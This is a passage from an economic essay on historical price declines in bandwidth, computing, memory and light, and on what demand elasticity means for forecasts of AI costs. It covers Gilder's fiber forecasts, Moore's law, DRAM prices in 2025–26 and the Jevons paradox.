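No realistic growth in traffic could have made up for this. If customers double the capacity they buy each year while its price falls by 70%, a seller's revenue falls by 40% a year. To keep revenue constant, customers would have to buy 3.3 times as much capacity each year as the year before. If demand had grown 12.6-fold a year, as the myth held, revenue would have almost quadrupled annually, so a company that believed the claim could plan for steep price cuts and still expect to repay its debts.

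Traffic was also a poor guide to what customers would pay. By Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, American cell phone companies earned about $49 billion in 2000, at least twice as much as internet providers, while carrying less than a tenth of the traffic. Customers paid at least 25 times as much per bit for mobile calls as for internet data.

Global Crossing, an undersea cable company and Gilder's favorite stock, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Rivlin calls it the fourth-largest bankruptcy up to that time and says more than a dozen other large telecom companies also failed. The stocks Gilder recommended in his newsletter had lost 75% of their value since the start of 2000, and half his subscribers had joined near the peak. Gilder was broke and had a lien on his house.

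The bankruptcies didn't take the cables out of use. A company that has shed its debts can profit at prices that would have ruined the original owner, and one desperate for cash may sell for even less. Channel Futures' *IP Transit Victim of Price Wars* describes carriers in bankruptcy, or just out of it, selling to large customers for about a third of the usual wholesale rate. Some long-distance prices recovered briefly. Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* reports that the price on the New York–Los Angeles route rose 27% between June and September 2002.

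### The wholesale price record

Internet providers buy transit, a service in which a larger network carries their traffic to and from the rest of the internet, and pay monthly for each megabit per second of capacity. The table includes the New York–Los Angeles circuit as a rough guide to earlier prices, but a circuit between two cities is a different product, so the first two rows and the later ones don't form a single series.

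| Year | Price per megabit per second, per month | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about $970 | Leased circuit, New York–Los Angeles |
| Early 2002 | under $81 | Leased circuit, New York–Los Angeles |
| 2008 | $13 | Transit in London, 1-gigabit port |
| 2013 | $1.50 | Transit in London, 10-gigabit port |
| 2015 | $1.00 | Transit in London, 10-gigabit port |
| 2026 | $0.08 | Transit in major US and European cities, 400-gigabit port |

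Transit became about 160 times cheaper between 2008 and 2026, with prices falling about 25% a year. The prices are medians from the research firm TeleGeography. The first two come from Fierce Network's *IP transit prices fall sharply*, the third from ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015), and the latest from Boudreau's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026).

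Part of the price drop is a bulk discount. The 2008 price was for a port that cost $13,000 a month in total, and the 2026 price is for one that costs about $32,000 a month. A network that upgraded from the first to the second would get 400 times the capacity for about two and a half times the monthly bill.

Prices are also falling more slowly. Boudreau reports that prices for 100-gigabit ports fell 17% a year across a group of major cities between 2023 and 2026, but only 11 to 13% in hubs such as London, New York and Singapore. The lowest price on offer has stopped falling for now, at 3 cents, though Boudreau expects prices to fall further in nearly every market.

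### The household price record

Shane Greenstein and Ryan McDevitt estimated that quality-adjusted prices for American home broadband fell by no more than about 10% between 2004 and 2009, according to the blog Purple Motes, while the official price index for personal computers fell by half. The consumer price index for internet service was only 12% lower in 2026 than in 1997, according to the *Internet Services Inflation Calculator*, which republishes government data. The index fell by a fifth in 2007 alone and has since risen by a fifth. Allowing for general inflation, the fall since 1997 was about 57%. The producer price index for residential internet access was almost exactly the same in May 2026 as in December 2011, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026).

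Byrne and Corrado (2020), in *The Increasing Deflationary Influence of Consumer Digital Access Services*, think that such indexes miss most of the improvement. They divided American households' spending on internet access by the data those households received. This price per unit of data fell an average of 36% a year between 1988 and 2018, faster than transit prices have fallen since 2008. Their index for internet, mobile, cable and streaming services combined fell 12% a year, while the average price per user followed the nearly flat official figures. They concluded that the official indexes treated the quality of these services as almost unchanged for 30 years.

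Cheap capacity did reach households, mostly as more data for a similar monthly payment, but its value to them is harder to estimate. If a family on a flat rate switches from reading the news to watching it in high definition, its price per bit may fall by 99% even though its provider has changed nothing. The family values the video more than the text, or it wouldn't have switched, but probably not a hundred times as much. Byrne and Corrado mention earlier studies that valued connections by their characteristics and found price declines of about 15% a year in the 1990s and smaller ones in the 2000s. Their own 36% measures the fall in the price of data better than the fall in the price of what people use the data for.

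Whether broadband prices rose or fell in the latest figures depends largely on whether quality is held fixed. Researchers at the Benton Institute, which campaigns for wider broadband access, found that the average American plan became nearly 5% more expensive in 2025 because providers had added very fast plans. Plans offering 2 gigabits per second cost $179 a month on average, according to Telecompetitor's *2025 average price for internet increases due to new multi-gig offerings*. In *2025 Broadband Pricing Index*, written for the industry association USTelecom, Menko (2025) reported that popular plans had become 8.7% cheaper after inflation.

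*Are Broadband Prices Rising?* (Ford, 2026) used the same government survey to compare plans with the same speed, provider, technology and state in both years. Real prices fell by about 7 to 9%. This seems the better estimate of the change in quality-adjusted prices, and suggests that home broadband may finally be getting cheaper at a reasonable pace. But the price of a 100-megabit plan fell by just 0.5%, so a household that needs only a basic connection gained much less. The survey also leaves out discount plans for people on low incomes.

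### Why the home connection stayed expensive

Long-distance capacity accounted for a small part of households' internet bills even before its price collapsed. In 2000 a home internet user paid about $20 a month, and a modem carried an average of about 0.005 megabits per second while connected. If one subscriber in five was online at the busiest hour, and the provider paid the New York–Los Angeles rate for all of its subscribers' traffic, long-distance capacity would have cost about $1 per subscriber a month. Making it free would have cut the bill by about 5%.

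The share is probably even smaller now. If a household needs 5 megabits per second at the busiest hour, its provider can buy that much transit for 40 cents a month, while the average plan in Ford's 2024 data cost about $92.

Most of the rest pays for the local network, customer service, overheads and profit. A cable between two cities serves millions of people, so each pays very little for the trench, and better lasers can multiply the cable's capacity many times. The line to a house serves only one household, so better equipment can make it faster but can't spread the cost of digging over more customers. Dial-up access spread across almost the whole United States within a few years because it used existing phone lines, whereas broadband companies had to upgrade those lines or build new ones.

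Competition was also much weaker near the home. Technology Liberation Front's *Bandwidth prices fall sharply* (2008) counted about fourteen companies competing to sell backbone transit, while many households could choose only between a cable company and a phone company. A local provider has little reason to pass on savings from cheaper transit if its customers have no alternative. Ford's results are consistent with this. Prices fell most for fixed wireless service, which reaches the home by radio and lets new competitors avoid digging. The estimated drop was about 13%, though that figure is imprecise.

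In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in The American Prospect, Gilder blamed the glut on regulation and the "near deliberate starvation" of connections to homes and small businesses. Federal rules required phone companies to share their local lines with competitors, and he argued that nobody would build expensive lines without the prospect of monopoly profits. Paul Starr, the magazine's co-founder, replied that the rules dated from 1996, so they had been in force throughout the investment boom. He thought too few people wanted broadband at the price on offer.

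Starr's timing argument is a good argument against the idea that the rules caused the crash, since investors had known about the rules all along. It is weaker against Gilder's claim that the rules slowed construction near the home, because most of the boom was in long-distance cables. Starr himself reported that millions of potential customers still couldn't get local access. Allowing monopolies might have connected them sooner, but it would also have given the monopolists more freedom to keep prices high.

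Regulation can keep wholesale prices up too. South Korea sets the commercial terms on which domestic networks exchange traffic. The price of transit in Seoul is 82 cents per megabit, about three times the price in Singapore, and has fallen by only 4% a year since 2023, according to TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia*.

### Flat rates

Of these goods, home internet access has probably come closest to being too cheap to meter. Most American households pay a fixed monthly price, and few think about the cost of watching one more video.

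Odlyzko observes that communications companies have often stumbled or been forced into flat rates, and then benefited. In 1998 AT&T Wireless began selling large blocks of minutes with no extra charges for roaming or long distance. Odlyzko credits this plan with making American mobile calls much cheaper per minute than calls in most other countries.

In 2008, some providers were moving toward limits on home data use, even though internet transit had become 30 to 40% cheaper in major American cities over the previous year, according to Malik. Technology Liberation Front explained that neighbors share local capacity, which costs far more per megabit to expand than backbone capacity does. A provider may therefore want to ration use at busy times even when long-distance transmission costs it almost nothing.

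### Scoring Gilder

Gilder was right about the direction of change, and earlier than most. Many experts had dismissed wavelength-division multiplexing when he began promoting it. Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, told Rivlin that Gilder was the first person he knew of to see that nearly unlimited bandwidth would matter as much as the microprocessor had.

Gilder's rates were too high. Schmidt estimated that bandwidth was doubling about every 12 months, or growing eightfold in three years, compared with 512-fold under the law Gilder announced in 1998.

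His 1993 forecast gave a date of 2003, or 2006 with the 30% tolerance described earlier. By 2003, long-distance capacity cost less than a tenth of what it had three years before, so he was arguably right about wholesale bandwidth. His prediction that the phone companies' switching networks would become almost worthless looks much too early. Voice calls still brought in well over 80% of the revenue on American long-distance networks at the end of 2000, according to Coffman and Odlyzko. The phone companies also still owned the local lines, which turned out to be the bottleneck.

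Users did get a vast supply of data at a flat rate, but years later than Gilder expected and with a monthly bill. Most Americans who were online in 2001 still had slow modems, so the educational revolution he had predicted for that year couldn't have happened. His forecast for investors was the worst of all. According to Schmidt, Gilder expected a surplus to benefit the companies that created it, when in fact it leads to ruthless price competition.

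Gilder told Rivlin that he had misjudged the commercial effects, but that the technology had worked and the growth in traffic was real. He blamed the bankruptcies on deflation and high interest rates, which had hurt companies with large debts. He also argued that new infrastructure usually enriches the people who inherit it rather than the visionaries who build it, and that the crash would eventually seem fairly trivial.

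The point about inheritance has held up well. Content and cloud companies such as Google and Meta now dominate international capacity, according to TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2026* (2026). The financial excuse is less convincing, because the fiber companies' main problem was having far more capacity than customers needed. Gilder admitted to having led "a whole bunch of credulous people" to finance the fiber. To that extent his forecast was self-fulfilling, since bandwidth became cheap so quickly partly because investors had paid for too much of it.

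### Comparison with AI data centers

People who worry about spending on AI data centers often compare it with the fiber boom. In both cases, companies invested heavily before demand arrived, often with borrowed money. But fiber in the ground lasts for decades, while an AI chip is typically worth running for only a few years before newer ones replace it.

If 5% of a fiber network is in use and traffic doubles every year, customers will need all of it in a little over four years, or later if better lasers increase the capacity of each strand. The unused fiber loses almost no value in that time. If AI chips sat idle for four years while hardware costs kept falling by the 30% a year mentioned earlier, new chips with the same computing power would cost about a quarter of the original price. Buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, so an AI bust would still leave something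 useful behind.

The fiber's durability didn't protect the people who paid for it, however. Odlyzko pointed out that even in normal times, a 25-year lease on undersea capacity would meet a customer's needs for only about three years if their traffic doubled annually, because by then they would need almost ten times as much. The cables' long life mainly benefited later owners and users, who had cheap long-distance capacity for years. A glut of AI chips could also make AI very cheap for a while, but developers would have to keep buying new chips to maintain the supply, and they would do so only if prices covered the cost.

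Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a glut is coming. Altman said in June 2026 that computing power would stay scarce, and the head of Level 3 said much the same about fiber in 2000. Both ran companies that needed investors to finance more capacity. The share of idle chips and chip rental prices would be better evidence than their statements, just as unlit fiber and falling circuit prices were more informative than claims about traffic.

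## Computing: the forecast that held and where it stopped holding

Bandwidth became cheap within a few years, partly because investors had overpaid for it. The price of computing fell more steadily and for much longer. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted rapid growth in the number of components on a chip, and a slower version of his forecast, known as Moore's law, has held for about half a century. But some of the conditions that made chips cheaper had disappeared by 2005, and the price of computer memory has recently risen steeply. These changes matter for predicting the cost of AI because optimists often treat Moore's law as a precedent.

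### Moore's forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but also made it more likely that a defect would ruin the chip. The cost per component was then lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He also predicted that the manufacturing cost per component would fall by 90% in five years, or about 37% a year.

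Moore based his forecast of yearly doubling on a graph with only five points (Mollick, 2006), but it was accurate. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year since the first integrated circuits and that the cost per function had fallen several thousand-fold. Cost fell faster than the rate he had predicted for 1965 to 1970, though the reported fall includes the early 1960s.

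In 1975 Moore also worked out where the growth had come from. Complexity had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. That left a factor of about 100 for what he called circuit and device cleverness, which mainly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. He thought engineers could get only another factor of four from cleverness, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade and that chips would have several million components by 1985.

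AI forecasters need to make the same distinction between repeatable and one-off savings, and Moore's attempt is encouraging because he correctly predicted the new, slower rate. But he expected the slowdown to begin around 1980 because he assumed that a dense new type of memory chip would succeed. It failed because natural background radiation corrupted the data. According to Mollick, the slowdown therefore came almost immediately, and actual chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast.

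The forecast of doubling every two years has held up well. The 50-million-fold increase since the 1970s that Jones and Tonetti cite amounts to between 25 and 26 doublings in about 50 years. The 18-month version that Altman quoted comes from memory chips, whose capacity once quadrupled every three years. Over 50 years, doubling every 18 months would produce an increase more than 300 times as large as doubling every two years.

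Mollick argues that Moore's law seems more accurate than it was because people kept revising it. Moore began with the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, and by the early 1980s the industry was applying the law to the density of memory chips. This is a fair objection to calling it one 60-year forecast. Moore's 1965 forecast still deserves credit because it gave a number and a date and came true. He also correctly predicted that integrated circuits would lead to home computers and portable phones, though he gave no dates for those.

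### Transistor count, cost and speed

People often use "Moore's law" for three different claims: that chips hold more transistors, that each transistor costs less, and that chips run faster. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, relates the first two with a simple identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing each square millimeter of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment typically made the smallest features on a chip 30% narrower. A transistor then needed about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fitted on the same chip. If processing a given area cost no more than before, each transistor cost half as much. That is a fall of 21% a year with a new generation every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, or 29% a year with one every two years.

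Processing became more expensive with each generation. But manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips, and this brought the cost per square millimeter back down. Without larger wafers, the number of transistors could have kept doubling while the cost of each one fell much more slowly.

Higher speed depended on another relationship, called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. A transistor that is 30% shorter can switch in about 30% less time, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run about 40% faster. Each transistor also uses half the power, so a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area produces no more heat. For several decades, shrinking transistors therefore made chips faster as well as cheaper.

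### The cost of computation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus measured the cost of computation directly instead of counting transistors. He compared 253 devices by how many standard computations they could perform per second. His unit of speed is roughly that of a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For later machines he used more demanding tests, such as playing chess or simulating a car crash. He included each machine's operating costs and a yearly charge for its purchase price, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

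After inflation, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, an average of 17% a year. Relative to wages, it fell by a factor of 73 trillion. Errors in the data could hardly change the overall trend, although Nordhaus warns that estimates from before 1945 may be far off.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the series to 2022 using only processor chips. The table gives both sets of estimates as yearly percentages. The Nordhaus rows compare the typical machine of one period with that of the next.

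| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computation |
|---|---|
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 1% |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 5% |
| 1940s to 1950s | 32% |
| 1950s to 1960s | 35% |
| 1960s to 1970s | 27% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 25% |
| 1980s to 1990s | 52% |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 45% |
| 2000–05, ordinary processors | 36% |
| 2005–15, ordinary processors | 19% |
| 2015–22, ordinary processors | 3% |
| 2006–15, graphics processors | 28% |
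| 2015–22, graphics processors | 17% |

The early rows show that even a long record can give little sign of a coming change in trend. A forecaster in 1940 had 90 years of data and no reason to expect costs to start falling by a third every year. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan at addition, averaging 75 seconds to the operator's 120. Electricity's long decline likewise gave little sign that it would stop.

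The last two rows are the most relevant to AI, because developers train and run most models on graphics processors or similar chips. The 17% annual fall in cost in those rows is well below the 30% that Gundlach and colleagues use for AI hardware. Coyle and Hampton's data end in 2022 and cover arithmetic at a fixed precision, so they leave out the savings from AI developers' move to lower precision. This may explain part of the gap. Hardware costs would take over 12 years to fall tenfold at 17% a year, compared with six and a half years at 30%.

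### Why the decline lasted

Memory chips gave the industry a standard product to improve. DRAM, the type computers use as working memory, repeats the same small cell many times, which makes it easy to design and worth making with the newest equipment. Manufacturers sold it in enormous quantities and could apply what they learned from one batch to the next. Nuclear builders had no comparable product, since even plants with the same reactor often differed from site to site.

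Shrinking transistors also made them cheaper, faster and more efficient at the same time, whereas a utility that adopted hotter steam got more electricity per ton of coal but had to buy expensive steel. Cheaper computers then helped engineers design the next generation of chips.

Coordination was another advantage. A company that makes lenses for chip factories gains little by finishing early if the chemicals for the same generation aren't ready. In the early 1990s, a US research consortium sponsored a technology roadmap that listed what the industry would need from suppliers and when. It later became international. Flamm credits it with shortening the time between generations from three years to two for more than a decade. Moore's law was therefore partly a schedule that companies tried to meet. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry *2015* calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

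Chipmakers also avoided most of the obstacles that nuclear builders faced. They did their hardest work inside factories, and no regulator had to license each new processor. But governments could still affect prices. Flamm attributes the slower fall in memory prices between 1985 and 1995 to US and European trade disputes with Asian producers.

### The end of faster clocks

Dennard scaling broke down around 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but the power each one used no longer fell in proportion, so faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply. Intel and its competitors stopped relying on higher clock speeds.

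The industry's planners hadn't expected this. The 2001 edition of the roadmap projected clock speeds of about 6.7 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in 2007 and almost 29 gigahertz in 2016. According to Flamm, the fastest processor Intel had shipped until shortly before 2020 ran at 4 gigahertz, about a seventh of the 2016 projection. The roadmap had helped suppliers coordinate to deliver smaller transistors on time, but coordination couldn't remove the physical limit on speed.

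Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores work well for tasks that programmers can divide up, but they help less with other tasks, a limit described by Amdahl's law. Intel desktop chips improved by about 58% a year on tests of general computing between 1995 and 2000, but by only 17% a year between 2005 and 2016.

How much cheaper computing has become this century therefore depends on the task. By Coyle and Hampton's estimates, the cost of running many tasks at once fell almost a thousandfold between 2000 and 2022, whereas the cost of finishing a single task quickly fell only a little over tenfold. When clock speeds stopped rising, AI was affected less than ordinary software because most of its arithmetic is easy to divide among thousands of small processing units.

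### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Intel told investors in 2015 that its transistors were still getting cheaper. Flamm's breakdown of the company's figures shows that processing a given area of silicon cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002, but each transistor needed about 4% as much area. The cost per transistor therefore fell by almost 90%, or 17% a year.

Many of Intel's competitors reported the opposite. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them, complained that costs had stopped falling or were falling much more slowly with the generation introduced around 2012. Samsung's head of marketing for contract manufacturing said in 2015 that its cost per transistor had risen and would keep rising.

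Both accounts could be true because they cover different costs. Intel's figures probably leave out research and development, while a customer also has to pay for designing its chip. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A design cost of $270 million adds $270 to each chip if a company sells a million of them, but only $2.70 if it sells 100 million. The companies that sell the most chips may therefore have kept benefiting from new generations after companies with lower sales stopped.

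Flamm also distrusts Intel's figures. They show transistors shrinking by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations, which looks more like a trend line than a measurement. One study found no slowdown in the fall of Intel's quality-adjusted prices, but Flamm argues that it omitted important characteristics of the chips. He concludes that the decline in manufacturing costs has slowed a great deal.

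Newer evidence mostly supports him. Google's Milind Shah told a 2023 industry conference that the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometer generation of about 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops an alternative to shrinking transistors, had argued this since 2014. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analyst report from Creative Strategies, finds that the cost per transistor is rising in the two newest generations from TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer.

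However, according to Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out that the charts of rising costs then in circulation all came from one consultancy's model. His objection predates Google's chart, but it is still hard to answer because manufacturers keep their costs secret.

Even the prices chipmakers charge are uncertain. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a report that TSMC's 2-nanometer wafers would cost 10 to 20% more than the previous generation's. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, gives an increase of about 66%. For example, if the new process fits 30% more transistors on a wafer, each transistor would cost 8 to 15% less under the first estimate and about 28% more under the second.

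For buyers of advanced chips, the cost per transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year for decades, but it has probably fallen little or not at all since about 2012. This is partly because of factory costs. A leading-edge factory now costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to the trade site Abachy, and the larger wafers that Intel expected to lower its costs around 2012 never arrived. AI chips can still improve through better designs and lower precision, but their makers can't count on much help from cheaper transistors.

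### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Memory is a good test of whether a long price decline can reverse, because DRAM prices fell for decades and AI has suddenly increased demand. Flamm's estimates show how uneven the decline was even before the AI boom. The first five rows below use average world prices, and the last three use South Korean export contracts.

| Period | Yearly change in DRAM prices |
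|---|---|
| 1974–80 | −46% |
| 1980–85 | −43% |
| 1985–90 | −25% |
| 1990–95 | −17% |
| 1995–99 | −46% |
| 1999–2005 | −29% |
| 2005–11 | −38% |
| 2011–16 | +2% |

DRAM prices began to rise steeply in 2025. The research firm TrendForce put the industry's revenue at about $41 billion in the third quarter of that year. A year later it was over $192.6 billion, according to Yicai's Chinese news report on TrendForce's figures, *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Manufacturers can't have increased their output nearly fivefold in a year, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. If they shipped 25% more memory, the average price rose about 3.7-fold. That would undo almost three years of decline at DRAM's long-run rate of 36% a year.

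The quarterly figures are less consistent. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimates that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 13 to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and would rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives increases of about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and 20% for the fourth, which would triple the price in nine months. It attributes these figures to TrendForce, which was citing other reports, so the lower estimates are probably more reliable for the last two quarters.

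A price can rise this much even when production costs don't. Manufacturers gave priority to AI servers, and factory and packaging capacity couldn't keep up with demand. By 2011, three companies already made 80 to 90% of the world's DRAM, so buyers have few alternatives. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters, but TrendForce said on December 1 that shipments were still growing. Han's sources may have meant the supply available to particular customers.

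Other buyers have had to cut back. Evertiq reports that higher memory prices are hurting notebook sales, that PC brands are putting smaller drives in mainstream models, and that smartphone makers are buying as little storage as they can. Cost is again limiting the use of memory, one of the cheapest goods per unit that industry has ever produced.

Memory has also become a large part of the cost of supplying AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips account for 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks doubtful because TrendForce expects total spending to grow by 50% that year, so these companies would have to spend about 9% less than in 2026 on everything else, including processors and buildings. Even at 47%, a doubling of memory prices would make the same equipment and buildings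 47% more expensive.

The shortage may not last. In November, TrendForce forecast that quarterly DRAM price increases would shrink to 0 to 5% in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would still be 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the start. But high prices encourage companies to build factories, and prices fell rapidly in the late 1990s after ten years of slower decline. The shortage probably won't matter for forecasts of AI costs in 2040, but it needs to be included in forecasts for 2027.

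### Which of the conditions AI shares

AI still has some of the advantages that made chips cheap. Its developers use standard, mass-produced chips, and they can improve their software without building anything. They also use AI to improve AI, much as engineers used cheaper computers to design better chips. That feedback helped sustain rapid progress in chips for decades, but it didn't prevent clock speeds from stalling.

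Dennard scaling won't return for AI, and transistors no longer reliably get cheaper. Coordination is also harder because a new AI data center needs processors, memory, buildings and power at the same time, while chipmakers' old roadmap covered companies in one industry. Memory makers and cloud companies have begun to coordinate through long-term agreements, whose price caps now cover nearly half of purchases, according to Yicai. These agreements protect the largest buyers and leave everyone else to compete for the remaining supply.

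### What cheap computing did not bring

Nordhaus's seven-trillion-fold figure leaves out software and other things a useful computer system needs. These became the larger cost because hardware got cheaper much faster. Flamm cites estimates that quality-adjusted prices for mass-market software fell by 6 to 20% a year. If a system costs $80 for hardware and $20 for software, and hardware gets 30% cheaper each year and software 10%, then after ten years the hardware costs about $2 and the software about $7. The salaries of the people who maintain the system haven't fallen, so for most organizations they will soon cost more than either the hardware or the software.

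Cheap computing was also slow to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories had been just as slow to gain from electricity, the example Narayanan and Kapoor later applied to AI. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half only in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity surged.

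David's explanation was that owners first used electricity in factories designed for steam. A steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, and many owners simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The bigger savings came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners rearrange the factory and shut down one machine without stopping the others. But an owner whose old building was still profitable had little reason to make the change quickly.

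The evidence since 1990 partly supports him. Coyle and Hampton review studies that found computing and communications played a major role in faster American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. But productivity growth then slowed in many countries, while computation continued to get much cheaper until about 2015. They blame a lack of investment in skills and organization, rather than a lack of computing power, for holding productivity back, and cite evidence that only a minority of firms manage to use digital technology to become more productive.

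David's comparison suggests that delay is normal, but it doesn't show how long the delay will be for another technology or whether the gains will last. Someone who believed Moore in 1965 and expected cheap chips to speed up national productivity growth would have waited about 30 years for the faster growth, which then lasted ten years.

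## Whether cheaper units mean smaller bills

Computation has become trillions of times cheaper, yet computers still account for about 3% of American business income, by Jones and Tonetti's figures, because businesses responded to lower prices by computing far more. An AI customer's bill also depends on how much more they buy as prices fall. Forecasters have found the amount people buy harder to predict than the price, because they can extend a price trend but have to guess what people will do with a cheaper good.

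### How spending responds to price

The price elasticity of demand, written *ε* (epsilon), is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when price falls by 1%. If it is constant, the quantity is

*Q* = *A* × *p*^(−*ε*)

where *p* is the price and *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as customers' incomes and the quality of the product. Multiplying by the price gives the bill:

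bill = *A* × *p*^(1 − *ε*)

If *A* stays the same, a lower price shrinks the bill when *ε* is below 1 and raises it when *ε* is above 1. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month on AI and the price falls by 90%. With *ε* at 0.5, the firm uses 3.2 times as much AI and its bill falls to $316. With *ε* at 1.5, it uses 32 times as much and its bill rises to $3,160.

When a price changes a lot, the calculated elasticity depends on the formula used. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) describes a shopper who buys 25% more bread when the price halves, and calls this an elasticity of 0.5, since 25 is half of 50. The constant-elasticity formula gives 0.32.

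A bigger problem is that *A* rarely stays the same. Suppose the price of AI halves in a year and use quadruples. Dividing the logarithm of the change in use by the logarithm of the change in price gives 2, ignoring the sign, which looks like very elastic demand. But if better models would have doubled use even at the old price, the price cut caused only one of the two doublings, and the elasticity is 1. The customer's bill doubles because the product improved, and it would have doubled without the price cut.

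### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would raise Britain's coal consumption, though some of his contemporaries hoped they would make its coal last longer. Economists now call this effect the Jevons paradox. In Scottish ironmaking, one of his examples, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, while the industry's total coal consumption rose tenfold. Scottish iron output must therefore have grown more than 30-fold.

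Greater efficiency works like a price cut. Suppose a furnace needs half as much coal per ton of iron, and coal is its only cost. Iron then costs half as much, customers buy 2^*ε* times as much of it, and the furnaces burn 2^*ε*/2 times as much coal. Coal consumption rises only if *ε* exceeds 1, the same condition as for a rising bill. In practice *ε* has to be higher still, because coal is only part of the cost of iron and halving the coal lowers the price by less than half.

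Jevons's figures don't show that iron met this condition. Railways and a growing population would have raised the demand for iron at any price. Scottish ironmakers also took business from other regions, so their growth overstates how much total British demand responded to lower prices.

In the case of AI, tokens correspond to the iron, and computing power and electricity correspond to the coal. The paradox therefore holds only if better efficiency leads AI companies to use more computing power and electricity. An increase in token use alone doesn't show this, though people often treat it as an example of the paradox.

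### Two centuries of cheaper light

Light has one of the longest price records of any good. William Nordhaus, who later measured the cost of computation, traced the price of light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what an old 100-watt bulb gives in 40 minutes, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992, without adjusting for inflation. An average worker had to work more than five hours to buy that much light in 1800, and less than half a second in 1992.

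In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006) tracked both the price and the consumption of light in the United Kingdom. By 2000, light cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price after inflation, and each person used about 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person had therefore roughly doubled. Income per person had risen 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light had fallen to about a seventh of its 1800 level.

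The simple ratio of logarithms for those two centuries is 1.1, which would mean that cheaper light raised the bill if income had no effect on use. But richer people buy more light. If use would have grown in proportion to income at a constant price, lower prices account for only a 430-fold increase in use, and the elasticity is about 0.76. On that assumption, cheaper light reduced the bill, but rising incomes increased it by more.

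The elasticity also changed over time. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), Fouquet and Pearson estimated that it rose to 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s and then fell rapidly in the 20th century. This makes sense, since many Victorian households could barely light a room, while their grandchildren could already light every room as brightly as they liked. A tenfold price fall makes the bill five times larger at an elasticity of 1.7 but cuts it by two thirds at 0.5. A forecaster in 1890 could therefore have measured the response to cheaper light correctly and still have badly overestimated later lighting bills.

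### Demand forecasts that missed

US energy use rose by about 4% a year between 1960 and 1973. At that rate it would have almost tripled by 2000, but it rose by only about 30%. Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey (2002) reviewed forecasts from the 1970s in *What Can History Teach Us?* and found that actual use in 2000 was near the bottom of the forecast range. The highest forecasts were almost twice the actual figure. Forecasters hadn't foreseen how much more efficient the economy would become after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, and they had been too confident in their numbers.

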